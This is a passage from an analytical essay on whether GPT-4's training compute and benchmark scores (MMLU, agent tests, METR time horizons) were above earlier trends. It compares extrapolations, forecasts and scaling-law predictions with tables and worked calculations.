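Arithmetic also gave a reason to expect faster growth. In the same paper, the compute of ordinary models was doubling about every six months, faster than that of the large ones. Ordinary models used about a fortieth of the compute in early 2022, and at those rates they would have caught up with the "large-scale" group in about six years, so one of the two trends had to change eventually.

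The paper also reports that, across all models from 2010 to 2022, training compute doubled every 5.6 months, or grew 4.4x a year. Growing GPT-3's compute at that rate gives 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, within 10% of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. This prediction uses no data from GPT-4 or anything later, but it depends on choosing the growth rate of the whole field over that of the largest models, and on starting from GPT-3 when larger models existed. Starting from Megatron-Turing NLG, the same rate gives 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the estimate.

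Even older growth rates would have predicted GPT-4's compute poorly. Sevilla and colleagues report that Amodei and Hernandez found a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018, and that Lyzhov found one of more than two years for 2018 to 2020. Extrapolated from GPT-3, the first rate gives about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for March 2023 and the second gives less than 10²⁴.

### Release dates and training dates

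All of these comparisons date models by their public release. When Filan asked about this, Sevilla said Epoch uses that date because it often doesn't know when training began. He added that he would expect companies' internal models to be two or even four times larger than their public ones.

GPT-4 was an internal model of this kind for seven months. Its training ended in August 2022, 2.2 years after GPT-3. Measured to that date, training compute grew 6.7x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, well above Epoch's range. Growth of 4x a year would have reached 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by then, and GPT-4 used three times as much.

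This comparison is inconsistent, however, because it changes GPT-4's date but not GPT-3's. OpenAI must also have finished training GPT-3 before publishing it. If the delay was seven months for both models, the interval between them is unchanged and the rate stays at 4.5x. If GPT-3's delay was only two months, the rate becomes 5.8x. The rate between the dates when training ended therefore depends on how much longer OpenAI held back GPT-4 than GPT-3. If a company starts spending more time on safety testing, its compute will seem to grow more slowly than it does when models are dated by release.

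### The residuals together

The table gives GPT-4's compute as a multiple of what each baseline predicts, so 1.0 is exactly on trend. The last column repeats the calculation for the range that the leaked hardware figures support, 1.5 to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Starting point and growth rate | Predicted FLOP | GPT-4 ÷ prediction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.9x (frontier models before GPT-3) | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.3 | 0.2–0.5 |
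| GPT-3, 5x (top of Epoch's 2024 range) | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 | 0.5–1.2 |
| GPT-3, 4.4x (all models, 2010 to 2022) | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 | 0.8–1.7 |
| GPT-3, 4x (bottom of Epoch's 2024 range) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 | 1.0–2.2 |
| PaLM, 5x | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 | 1.3–3.0 |
| PaLM, 4x | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 | 1.6–3.7 |
| GPT-3, 3.2x (notable models before GPT-3) | 8.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 | 1.9–4.2 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, 4.4x | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 | 2.1–4.8 |
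| GPT-3, 4x, with GPT-4 at August 2022 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 | 2.2–5.0 |
| 2022 line for large-scale models, 2.3x | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 11 | 8–17 |

The choice of baseline matters more than the uncertainty in GPT-4's compute. Plausible estimates of that compute span a factor of 2.3, while the predictions from the different baselines span a factor of 35.

Most of the residuals are above 1, but this is partly because of which baselines are in the table, so counting them is a poor way to judge whether GPT-4 broke the trend. I give most weight to the residuals that compare a record-holder with an earlier record-holder and use a growth rate from a large sample, which range from 0.7 to about 3. GPT-4's compute was probably somewhat above what a careful observer in 2022 would have predicted for the next record, and close to the trend line extended from GPT-3.

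GPT-4 could have broken the trend by a very large margin only if the leak was badly wrong. The leaked cluster could plausibly have done at most about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the time available, which would have put GPT-4 only 2.5 times above the 5x line.

### Tests for a break in the line

A single model can be above a trend line by chance. A break in the trend would mean that later models stayed on a higher or steeper line. Epoch AI tested for this by comparing a plain exponential with a curve whose growth rate changes once, a curve that can also jump to a new level, and a hyperbola, whose growth rate keeps rising.

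Epoch compared the curves mainly by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A lower BIC is better. Epoch also refitted each curve to 1,000 random resamples of the data to see how often the best-scoring curve changed.

For notable language models since June 2017, adding a jump to the exponential trend improves the fit too little to justify the extra parameters. The best date for a jump is November 2022, which is suggestive because Epoch's list dates GPT-3.5 to that month and GPT-4 came four months later. But the curve with the jump has a BIC 12 points worse than the plain exponential's, which by the usual conversion means odds of about 400 to 1 in favour of the plain exponential. It is also slightly worse at predicting models left out of the fit.

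The result looks less decisive in the resamples than those odds suggest. The jump is preferred in 35% of them, and the 90% interval for its date runs from January 2018 to November 2023. After November 2022 the fitted growth rate is 71x a year, with an interval from about 4x to almost 10,000x. Eighteen months of scattered data were too little to estimate a new trend precisely, even if there was one.

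The trend is clearer for the ten largest language models, which scatter much less around their line. Here a break does improve the fit, in 98% of resamples, but it falls in June 2020, just after GPT-3, and growth slows to about 5x a year. The interval for the date ends in December 2021, before OpenAI had finished training GPT-4. Epoch's explanation is that language models had been catching up with the largest AI systems of other kinds and had done so by mid-2020.

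These tests are weaker evidence against a break at GPT-4 than they may appear, because each curve allows only one break. In the top-ten data, that break is the slowdown around 2020, so the tests would not detect a second, smaller shift in 2023. Epoch's results do rule out a change at GPT-4 much larger than the earlier one.

### What forecasters expected

The forecasting site Metaculus opened its question *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* (2022) in January of that year. It shows a community median of 1.3 × 10²⁵ from 46 forecasters, with the middle half of the distribution between 4.9 × 10²⁴ and 2.9 × 10²⁵. The question resolved at 2.1 × 10²⁵, 1.6 times the median and inside that middle half.

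The question closed on 31 December 2023, so forecasters could have revised their numbers after GPT-4 came out in March and after the SemiAnalysis leak in July. Their forecast would be a good result if it dated from before the release. The resolution value also matches Epoch's estimate, so it adds no independent evidence about the true figure.

A second Metaculus question suggests lower expectations. Barnett (2022) opened *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many petaFLOPs will be used* at the end of November 2022, and its 24 forecasters arrived at 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only about one and a half times PaLM's compute. The question stayed open until January 2025 and resolved as ambiguous, but many of the forecasts were probably made early, since estimates around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP were easy to find by mid-2023. *GPT-4 Predictions*, which certainly predates the release, forecast 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

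If those two lower numbers are representative, people who estimated GPT-4's compute before March 2023 were too low by a factor of four or five. An error of about that size would be natural for people who had watched the record grow slowly since 2020 and did not expect it to catch up with the trend all at once.

Daniel Kokotajlo did not make this mistake. Filan mentions a story about the coming years that Kokotajlo wrote in about 2021, in which the largest model of 2024 has used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch estimates the same number for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google released in December 2023.

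### The largest runs since GPT-4

Epoch AI estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard (last updated on 5 November 2026) that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The growth of 4.5x a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4 is within that interval.

The next table extends the trend lines that start at GPT-3 to later record-sized runs, using the compute and dates in Epoch AI's list. The last row comes from *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026), which cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

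| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to 4x line | Relative to 5x line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | by October 2026 | nearly 10²⁷ | about 0.5 | about 0.1 |

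GPT-4 is not unusual among these models. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10²⁶ FLOP and is slightly further above the 4x line than GPT-4. It was trained with seven times the compute of Gemini Ultra, the previous record, so a jump the size of GPT-4's has happened at least once more.

The record for training compute has grown more slowly than 5x a year. It grew 4.2x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, and about 3.9x a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. The dashboard's rate is higher because it tracks the five largest language models, which started from a lower base. Just before GPT-3 came out, the five largest on Epoch AI's list averaged about 3 × 10²² FLOP (again as a geometric mean), a tenth of GPT-3's compute. Epoch AI reports that the top-five trend has since risen about 10,000-fold, which would put it at roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, somewhat less than Grok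 4 used.

Estimates for later models are no firmer than GPT-4's. Epoch has published two figures for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025: 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in one list and 6.4 × 10²⁵ in another. The higher figure is almost exactly on the trend line of 4x growth per year from GPT-3, and the lower one is less than a third of the trend's value at that date.

After GPT-4, the largest models were often not the best. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most of the leading models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, even as the largest runs grew 5x a year. Developers had found that extra post-training improved a model more cheaply than a bigger pre-training run. GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5 for this reason.

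Chips were scarce as well. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. Josh You also estimated that a 10²⁷ FLOP training run would use at least 200,000 of them, and expected no new main run of that size before 2027.

If the New York Times figure is right, GPT-6 Astra came close to that total in 2026, although the figure may include post-training, which You's forecast did not. Even so, its compute was about half of what 4x annual growth from GPT-3 would have reached by October 2026. Compute grew between 3x and 4x a year from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, depending on when in 2026 OpenAI released it, compared with 4.5x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

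## MMLU: the score that compute predicted and the score GPT-4 got

GPT-4's training compute was close to the long-run trend, but its score could still have been unusually high for that compute. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU with a previous record of 75.2%, by a fine-tuned version of PaLM. To judge whether that jump was larger than the extra compute would explain, we need a rule for predicting scores from compute, preferably one made before GPT-4's result was known. Stephen McAleese published one in *GPT-4 Predictions* in February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release.

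### From chips to a score

McAleese first forecast GPT-4's training compute by assuming that OpenAI used between 2,000 and 15,000 A100 chips for one to six months, with each chip doing 160 trillion operations a second. The middle of the resulting distribution was 5.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 18 times GPT-3's compute.

McAleese next turned compute into a model size and an amount of text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3 but would use much more compute. McAleese therefore kept GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and assumed 4 trillion training tokens, close to what Hoffmann and colleagues recommend for a model of that size.

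Those two numbers go into the Chinchilla formula for loss, here with its fitted constants:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.122 = 1.873 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It gives 2.002 nats for GPT-3, which has the same number of parameters, so all of the improvement comes from the extra text.

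Finally, McAleese calculated the loss of five earlier models in the same way and drew a straight line through their MMLU scores.

| Model | Calculated loss | MMLU score | Score on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 2.134 | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| GPT-3 | 2.002 | 43.9% | 52.6% |
| Gopher | 1.993 | 60.0% | 54.4% |
| Chinchilla | 1.934 | 67.6% | 66.6% |
| PaLM (540 billion parameters) | 1.924 | 69.3% | 68.5% |
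| GPT-4, as forecast | 1.873 | | 78.9% |

The line rises by about two points for every 0.01 drop in loss. At a loss of 1.873, it reaches 78.9%, which would have been a new record.

### How large was the miss?

GPT-4 scored 7.5 points above the forecast of 78.9%. McAleese reviewed the prediction after the release, calculated a relative error of 8.1%, and said it seemed fairly accurate. McAleese gave the forecast as 79.4%, but the half-point difference changes little.

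A commenter objected that relative error is the wrong measure for a score near 100%. The forecast implied that GPT-4 would get about 20% of the questions wrong, but it got 13.6% wrong. On this view, McAleese had predicted about 50% too many mistakes.

Both calculations are correct, but the commenter's is more informative. Relative error makes almost any forecast look good when the true score is high. Someone who predicted that GPT-4 would only match the old record of 75.2% would have had a relative error of just 13%. Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, avoids this problem. In log-odds, GPT-4 improved on PaLM by about twice as much as McAleese expected.

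### The same method with a better compute figure

The prediction could have missed because of the compute guess or because of the rule that turned compute into a score. Only an error in the rule would suggest that GPT-4 did unusually well for its compute. To separate the two, we keep McAleese's formula and line and change the inputs. The first row of the next table is McAleese's, and the rest are new calculations.

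| Inputs | Training compute (FLOP) | Calculated loss | Predicted MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's model: 175 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.873 | 78.9% |
| McAleese's full compute guess: 217 billion, 4.3 trillion | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.866 | 80.3% |
| Later compute estimate: 418 billion, 8.4 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.834 | 86.7% |
| Leaked design: 280 billion active parameters, 13 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.830 | 87.7% |

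The second and third rows use DeepMind's Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter to divide the compute between model size and training data. The third row is based on Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute, and its predicted score is 86.7%, 0.3 points above GPT-4's score.

The compute guess accounts for most of the miss. Raising it to Epoch's figure adds 6.4 points to the forecast. Correcting a small inconsistency adds another 1.4 points, because a model with 175 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens would use only three-quarters of the compute that McAleese had guessed. Together these corrections add 7.8 points to a forecast that was 7.5 points too low.

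McAleese's main mistake was assuming too few chips. The midpoint of the assumed range is about 5,500, while the leaked figure is 25,000. Readers commenting on *GPT-4 Predictions* had pointed out that OpenAI might well have more than 15,000.

The corrected prediction changes little across the range of compute estimates that the leaked hardware figures support, from 85.2% at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 88.8% at 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

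### How far the line can be trusted

An error of 0.3 points is much smaller than the method's normal error, so some of the agreement must be luck. GPT-3 and Gopher have almost the same calculated loss, but their MMLU scores are 16 points apart. The line passes between them, missing GPT-3 by 9 points and Gopher by 6. With this much scatter and only five models, the standard error of a prediction at GPT-4's loss is about 9 points, so even McAleese's original miss was within the normal error.

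GPT-J is a questionable point to include. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing on MMLU, while some trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. GPT-J's score of 27.3% is barely above the 25% that guessing gives, so it is weak evidence of how fast scores rise once a model has started to improve. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) leaves out any run less than five points above chance because such results are noisy. Applying that rule here removes GPT-J and makes the line steeper. The original forecast becomes 82.9%, closer to GPT-4's score, but the corrected one becomes about 93%, further from it.

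The straight line also predicts an impossible MMLU score of 116% at a loss of 1.69, the lowest the formula allows. Fitting the line to log-odds keeps every prediction below 100% and gives 82.6% for GPT-4 at Epoch's estimate of its compute. Also correcting for guessing raises the prediction to 92.6%, mostly because GPT-J's tiny margin over chance then has even more influence on the fit.

The losses are uncertain too. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to models with at most about 16 billion parameters, so GPT-4 is far outside the range they tested. They also trained those models on DeepMind's own text, so for GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4 the formula gives the loss that a model of the same size trained on that text would have reached, which may differ from their real loss.

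Another problem is that the formula describes dense models, while GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, according to the leak. The table counts only its 280 billion active parameters. Experts that are idle for one token still store knowledge for others, so the predicted score is probably too low. Counting all 1.8 trillion parameters as if they were dense gives 92.7%, which is probably too high. OpenAI also reportedly repeated some of the training text. Hoffmann and colleagues used each piece of text less than once on average, so their fit doesn't measure how much less a model learns from repeated text.

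Later research shows roughly how accurate such forecasts can be under good conditions. The 2025 scaling study predicted the benchmark scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute than those in its fit, with an average error below 3 points. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tried to predict MMLU accuracy late in a training run from checkpoints about 18 times earlier. The typical error was 5.8 points when the prediction used compute and 3.6 points when it used loss. McAleese's errors were likely to be at least that large, because he had to combine models from different laboratories, with different data, while the 2026 researchers could follow one model through one run.

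Plausible versions of the corrected forecast range from about 83% to 93%, and GPT-4's score of 86.4% is in the lower half of that range. A gain of 5 points beyond what compute predicted could easily have gone unnoticed, though a gain of 15 or 20 would have been clear.

### Comparing scores with compute directly

A simpler check compares scores with compute directly, without using the loss. PaLM used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, and GPT-4 about eight times as much as PaLM. If the trend was steady, the two increases should have produced similar gains in score.

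MMLU scores rose by 25.4 percentage points from GPT-3 to PaLM and by 17.1 from PaLM to GPT-4. The smaller second gain doesn't necessarily mean that progress slowed, because PaLM had only 30.7 points left to gain. Another 25 would have meant eliminating more than four-fifths of its mistakes.

Log-odds give a fairer comparison of the gains. GPT-3 gave 0.78 right answers for every wrong one, PaLM gave 2.26 and GPT-4 gave 6.35. The natural logarithms of those ratios are −0.25, 0.81 and 1.85, so log-odds rose by 1.06 from GPT-3 to PaLM and by 1.03 from PaLM to GPT-4.

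The log-odds scale still has a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%. MMLU's practical floor is 25%, the score expected from guessing, and its practical ceiling is below 100% because some official answers are wrong. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, cite an error rate of 6.49%. The next table extends the GPT-3-to-PaLM trend to GPT-4's compute on four scales. The last scale sets the maximum possible score at 93.5%, which is a simplification.

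| Scale | Gain, GPT-3 to PaLM | Gain, PaLM to GPT-4 | Predicted for GPT-4 | GPT-4 minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 25.4 | 17.1 | 95.1% | −8.7 |
| Log-odds | 1.06 | 1.03 | 86.9% | −0.5 |
| Log-odds, corrected for guessing | 1.45 | 1.14 | 89.8% | −3.4 |
| Log-odds, corrected for guessing and wrong answers in the key | 1.57 | 1.55 | 86.7% | −0.3 |

GPT-4's score is not above the trend on any of these scales. Correcting only for guessing makes it look a few points below the trend, but also allowing for errors in the answer key removes nearly all of that gap.

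The choice of starting model has a larger effect. A line in log-odds from Gopher to PaLM predicts about 79% for GPT-4, while a line from Chinchilla to PaLM predicts only 72%, which GPT-4 beat by almost 15 points. A critic could reasonably ask why GPT-3 should be the baseline.

PaLM used more than four times as much compute as Chinchilla, but Google put most of it into model size and trained on only 780 billion tokens. The loss formula gives PaLM a loss only 0.01 lower than Chinchilla's, and its MMLU score is only 1.7 points higher. The shallow line between them mainly reflects how differently the two developers divided their compute between model size and training data. It would predict GPT-4's score well only if OpenAI had divided its compute even more wastefully than Google.

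GPT-3 and PaLM are more alike, since both were trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. The line between them therefore comes closer to isolating the effect of compute, though it is still an imperfect guide because GPT-4 was reportedly trained on far more text per parameter than either. According to the formula and McAleese's line, dividing PaLM's compute between parameters and training text as DeepMind did for Chinchilla would have raised its predicted score from 68.5% to about 76%. On that calculation, better use of compute explains roughly 7 points of GPT-4's lead over PaLM, and the amount of compute about 11.

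### GPT-3.5 as the baseline

Replacing PaLM with GPT-3.5 hardly changes the result, because GPT-3.5's score of 70.0% and Epoch's estimate of its compute are both almost the same as PaLM's. The log-odds trend from GPT-3 through GPT-3.5 predicts 87.3% for GPT-4.

That agreement depends on Epoch's uncertain estimate. If GPT-3.5 was closer to a retrained GPT-3, then OpenAI raised the score by 26 points with no additional compute, which would make GPT-3.5 the model that broke the trend.

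McAleese's line doesn't settle which account is right. It predicts about 75% for a model with 175 billion parameters trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, the amount of text that Epoch's estimate implies, and 53% for one that size trained on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. GPT-3.5's actual score is between these predictions, but closer to 75%. Under either account, GPT-4's gain doesn't look too large for its added compute.

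### Most of the surprise came before GPT-4

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned the 2021 MMLU forecasts through Hypermind, a forecasting platform. Chinchilla's score exceeded them a year before GPT-4's did. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, notes that the forecasters had considered a score as high as Chinchilla's extremely unlikely by June 2022.

Steinhardt then made his own forecast in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022), published that July. He predicted that the record MMLU score would be 82% by the end of June 2023. Chinchilla and Minerva, Google's mathematics model, did well on different parts of MMLU, and he reasoned that a model that matched the better of the two on each part would score about 74%. The record had been rising by about 1.2 points a month, and a year at three-quarters of that pace would add 10.8 points, to reach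 85%. When he instead added up known improvements, he got 79%. He settled on 82% after allowing an 18% chance that no new record-setting language model would appear.

That calculation extrapolates scores over time and doesn't use an estimate of GPT-4's compute. It came closer than McAleese's forecast did seven months later. The crowd forecast on Metaculus was closer still, with a median of 83%, according to a comment on Steinhardt's post. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt found that GPT-4's score was at the 66th percentile of his own forecast. He credited the gain mainly to scaling up, as he had expected.

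Hypermind's forecasts were still too low. The updated median for June 2023 was 72.5%, less than the 74% that Steinhardt thought existing methods could reach. Forecasters submitted those predictions by mid-August 2022, the month OpenAI finished training GPT-4. GPT-4's score was far above the range they had predicted. However, one participant said that Hypermind's traders knew less about the subject than other forecasters, and recalled that the site had earlier limited how wide a forecast could be. That participant had not forecast the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score months before the public did.

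By the summer of 2022, people who followed the field closely expected a score in the low 80s, and GPT-4 beat their predictions by only 3 or 4 points. But Planned Obsolescence reports that GPT-4's programming and reasoning surprised many researchers, and an MMLU score gives only limited information about those abilities.

### What MMLU measures

MMLU's questions come from school, university and professional exams, and many mainly require knowing a fact. Paquin and Jain examined how 1,000 openly available models answered all 14,042 questions, and concluded that the total score mostly reflects how well a model retrieves facts. Earlier research they cite also supports this conclusion. Asking models to reason step by step does little for their MMLU scores and sometimes lowers them, but it helps a great deal on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor.

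Paquin and Jain's evidence for this conclusion is weaker than their summary suggests. They measured features of each question's wording, such as how many steps of reasoning it seemed to require, and together these explained less than 4% of the variation in difficulty. They also estimated each model's ability in science and mathematics separately from its ability in the other subjects, and found a correlation of 0.965 between the two. They stress that this is less than 1, which suggests that the test measures more than one thing, but they acknowledge that it is high enough for a single score to describe most models well.

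MMLU's emphasis on knowledge may be one reason its scores follow compute fairly closely. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models with more training can memorise more, which helps on questions about the world. Developers can also raise the score by training on similar questions, so compute is not the only influence.

An on-trend MMLU score could also miss an unusually large gain in some subjects. Only 19 of the 57 subjects, with 22% of the questions, are in science, technology and mathematics. If GPT-4 had gained 20 points more than expected in those subjects and matched expectations elsewhere, its total would have risen by only 4 to 7 points, depending on whether the average weights questions or subjects equally. That would be hard to distinguish from normal forecast error. Paquin and Jain studied only models with downloadable weights, so their results don't show whether GPT-4 improved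 unevenly in this way.

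## GPT-4 on measures that combine several tests

Combining several tests covers more of GPT-4's abilities than MMLU alone and averages out some of each test's quirks. Some analysts have related a model's combined scores to its compute, or used its scores on some tests to predict its scores on others. Later projects track a single overall measure of ability from year to year.

### Finnveden's curves

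In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, used the scores of eight models of different sizes in the GPT-3 paper to predict how larger models would do. He added Google's PaLM in 2022, in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, and GPT-4 in May 2023.

His first step was to put all the tests on one scale, on which guessing scores 0% and the likely maximum scores 100%:

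normalised score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

On WinoGrande, for example, each question has two options, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4 scored 87.5%, which is three-quarters of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

Next he estimated each model's reducible loss with the Chinchilla formula. For PaLM he entered the number of parameters and tokens. Doing the same for the smaller GPT-3 models would have underestimated their losses, because OpenAI trained all eight GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens and probably didn't use settings that let the small ones benefit from so much text. For those he worked backwards from the losses that OpenAI had reported.

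For GPT-4, Finnveden used Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and assumed that GPT-4 was as good as a model that split this compute between model size and training text as DeepMind recommends. The formula then gives a reducible loss of 0.145 nats, compared with 0.234 for PaLM.

Under this assumption, GPT-4 had to improve on PaLM by more than the extra compute alone would explain to land on Finnveden's curve. By the same formula, PaLM was only as good as a well-balanced model trained with about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what Google used. GPT-4 is therefore about 24 times ahead of PaLM on Finnveden's axis, although it used only about eight times as much compute.

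Finally, he fitted an S-shaped curve to the GPT-3 and PaLM scores on each test and checked where GPT-4 fell. OpenAI had published comparable GPT-4 scores for only four of the more than twenty tests he had been using. GPT-4 was above the curve on ARC, a set of school science questions, and on the curve on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. It was below the curve on WinoGrande, where the model has to work out what a pronoun refers to, and on DROP, which combines reading comprehension with arithmetic. GPT-4's average across the four tests was on trend.

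Finnveden had expected GPT-4 to do a little better than a standard model with the same compute, because OpenAI had probably improved its algorithms and had also fine-tuned GPT-4. On that view, an average score on the curve means that GPT-4 was slightly below trend.

Finnveden's method, which uses four tests, is probably too coarse to show whether OpenAI's better methods helped GPT-4 as much as two or three times the compute would have. Finnveden also tried it on PaLM 2, which Google released two months after GPT-4, and could not tell whether that model performed like one trained with 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP or one trained with 3.6 times as much (1.4 × 10²⁵).

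The tests also left little room for GPT-4 to score above the curve. It scored 96.3% on ARC and 95.3% on HellaSwag, so it could have beaten the curve by a few points at most. WinoGrande seems to leave more room, but that depends on the assumed maximum. Epoch AI's model database page, *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)*, lists 89% as the best score any model has reached. If the practical maximum is 90%, GPT-4's normalised score rises from 75% to 94%, and a WinoGrande score below the curve could mean only that the assumed maximum was too high.

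A reader raised a deeper objection, that S-curves extrapolate badly. In a symmetrical S-curve, how quickly scores first rise above chance determines how quickly they approach the maximum. The reader preferred a "broken" scaling law, which joins several power laws so that the later part can have its own slope. Finnveden replied that his data were too noisy to fit a slope to the last few points. As a compromise, he suggested fitting a separate power law only to scores above about 50%.

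He had already warned in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* that with noisy data it is hard to predict where an S-curve will start to level off until there are many points beyond the bend. Most of his points came from the GPT-3 family, which had not reached the bend on many tests. The result is good evidence against a huge jump on these four tests, but weak evidence about smaller ones.

### Predicting some of GPT-4's scores from others

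In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto left compute out of the prediction. They collected the scores of 77 openly available models from 21 families on eight standard tests. A family is a set of models that one developer trained in much the same way, such as the three sizes of Llama 2.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first sum accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. It gives positive weight to every test, and they interpret it as general ability. A second sum that emphasises mathematics and coding, and a third that mostly reflects programming, brought the total to about 97%.

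Their model has two parts:

log-odds of success on a new task = β · S + α

S = θ × log C + ν

S is the list of a model's underlying abilities and C is its training compute. The numbers β and α are the same for every model, but θ and ν vary by model family because some developers get more ability out of the same compute. S can be calculated directly from a model's scores, so we can use the first equation for GPT-4 without knowing C.

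Ruan and colleagues tested this on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model has to act over many steps. On each, they fitted the equation to all but the top 10% of models, then used it to predict the scores of that top 10%, which consisted of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. The models used for the fit were at about the level of GPT-3.5 or below, and scored more than 10 points lower than those in the top 10%.

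| Agent test | Typical error on the fitted models | Error on the models set aside |
|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |
| AgentBoard | 1.7 points | 6 points |

These figures are the square roots of the mean squared errors in the paper. The AgentBench prediction was very accurate. The AgentBoard prediction missed by three and a half times the typical error of the fit, which is respectable for a jump of that size, but the paper's word "precisely" slightly overstates its accuracy.

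HumanEval has the largest weight in both predictions, and GPT-4's score on it varies a lot with the source. OpenAI reported 67.0%, but Ruan and colleagues ran the test themselves and got 90% for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 87% for the June version. By their weights, a HumanEval score 20 points lower would cut the predicted odds of success on AgentBench by about 40%. They tested GPT-3.5 the same way and got 77%, also well above OpenAI's figure, so their comparison of the two models is at least consistent.

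The result shows that GPT-4's performance as an agent was related to its ordinary test scores in much the same way as in weaker models. If OpenAI had made GPT-4 an exceptional agent without a matching rise in those scores, the predictions would have been far too low. But the calculation does not include compute, so it could not show whether all of GPT-4's scores were high for the compute it used. Ruan and colleagues also made no allowance for contamination, which could have raised the scores they started from.

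It is hard to say how well a model should score for its compute, because the relationship differs between model families. In Ruan and colleagues' data, general ability within a family rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, but the slopes vary widely. A tenfold increase in compute raised the ability measure by 0.52 in Llama 2 and by 0.13 in OPT, although Meta made both. When Ruan and colleagues used weaker open models to predict stronger ones' scores on four difficult tasks from compute alone, the errors ranged from 11 to 35 points. Predicting the same tasks from the models' other scores cut the errors to between 6 and 11 points. GPT-4 would have had to be very far from the trend to stand out from that much variation between families.

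The same data support how Finnveden placed PaLM. The largest Llama 2 model used 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly PaLM's compute after the loss formula adjusts it downward. It scored 69.8% on MMLU, half a point more than PaLM.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI models can do on their own, tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no ceiling, so in principle METR can use it to compare GPT-2 with models released many years later.

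Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from one second to 30 hours, and paid professionals to do most of them against the clock. Each model attempted each task about eight times. They then fitted a curve for each model:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

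Here σ is the logistic function (which turns log-odds into a probability), t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, because the formula gives a 50% chance of success when t equals h.

The horizons of leading models doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR put GPT-4's time horizon at 5.4 minutes. Epoch AI calculates that this was 36 times GPT-3's horizon and that GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's, and it finds both increases consistent with the longer trend. Doubling every 207 days would have given factors of 30 and 19 over the same periods, so both increases were slightly larger than the trend predicts.

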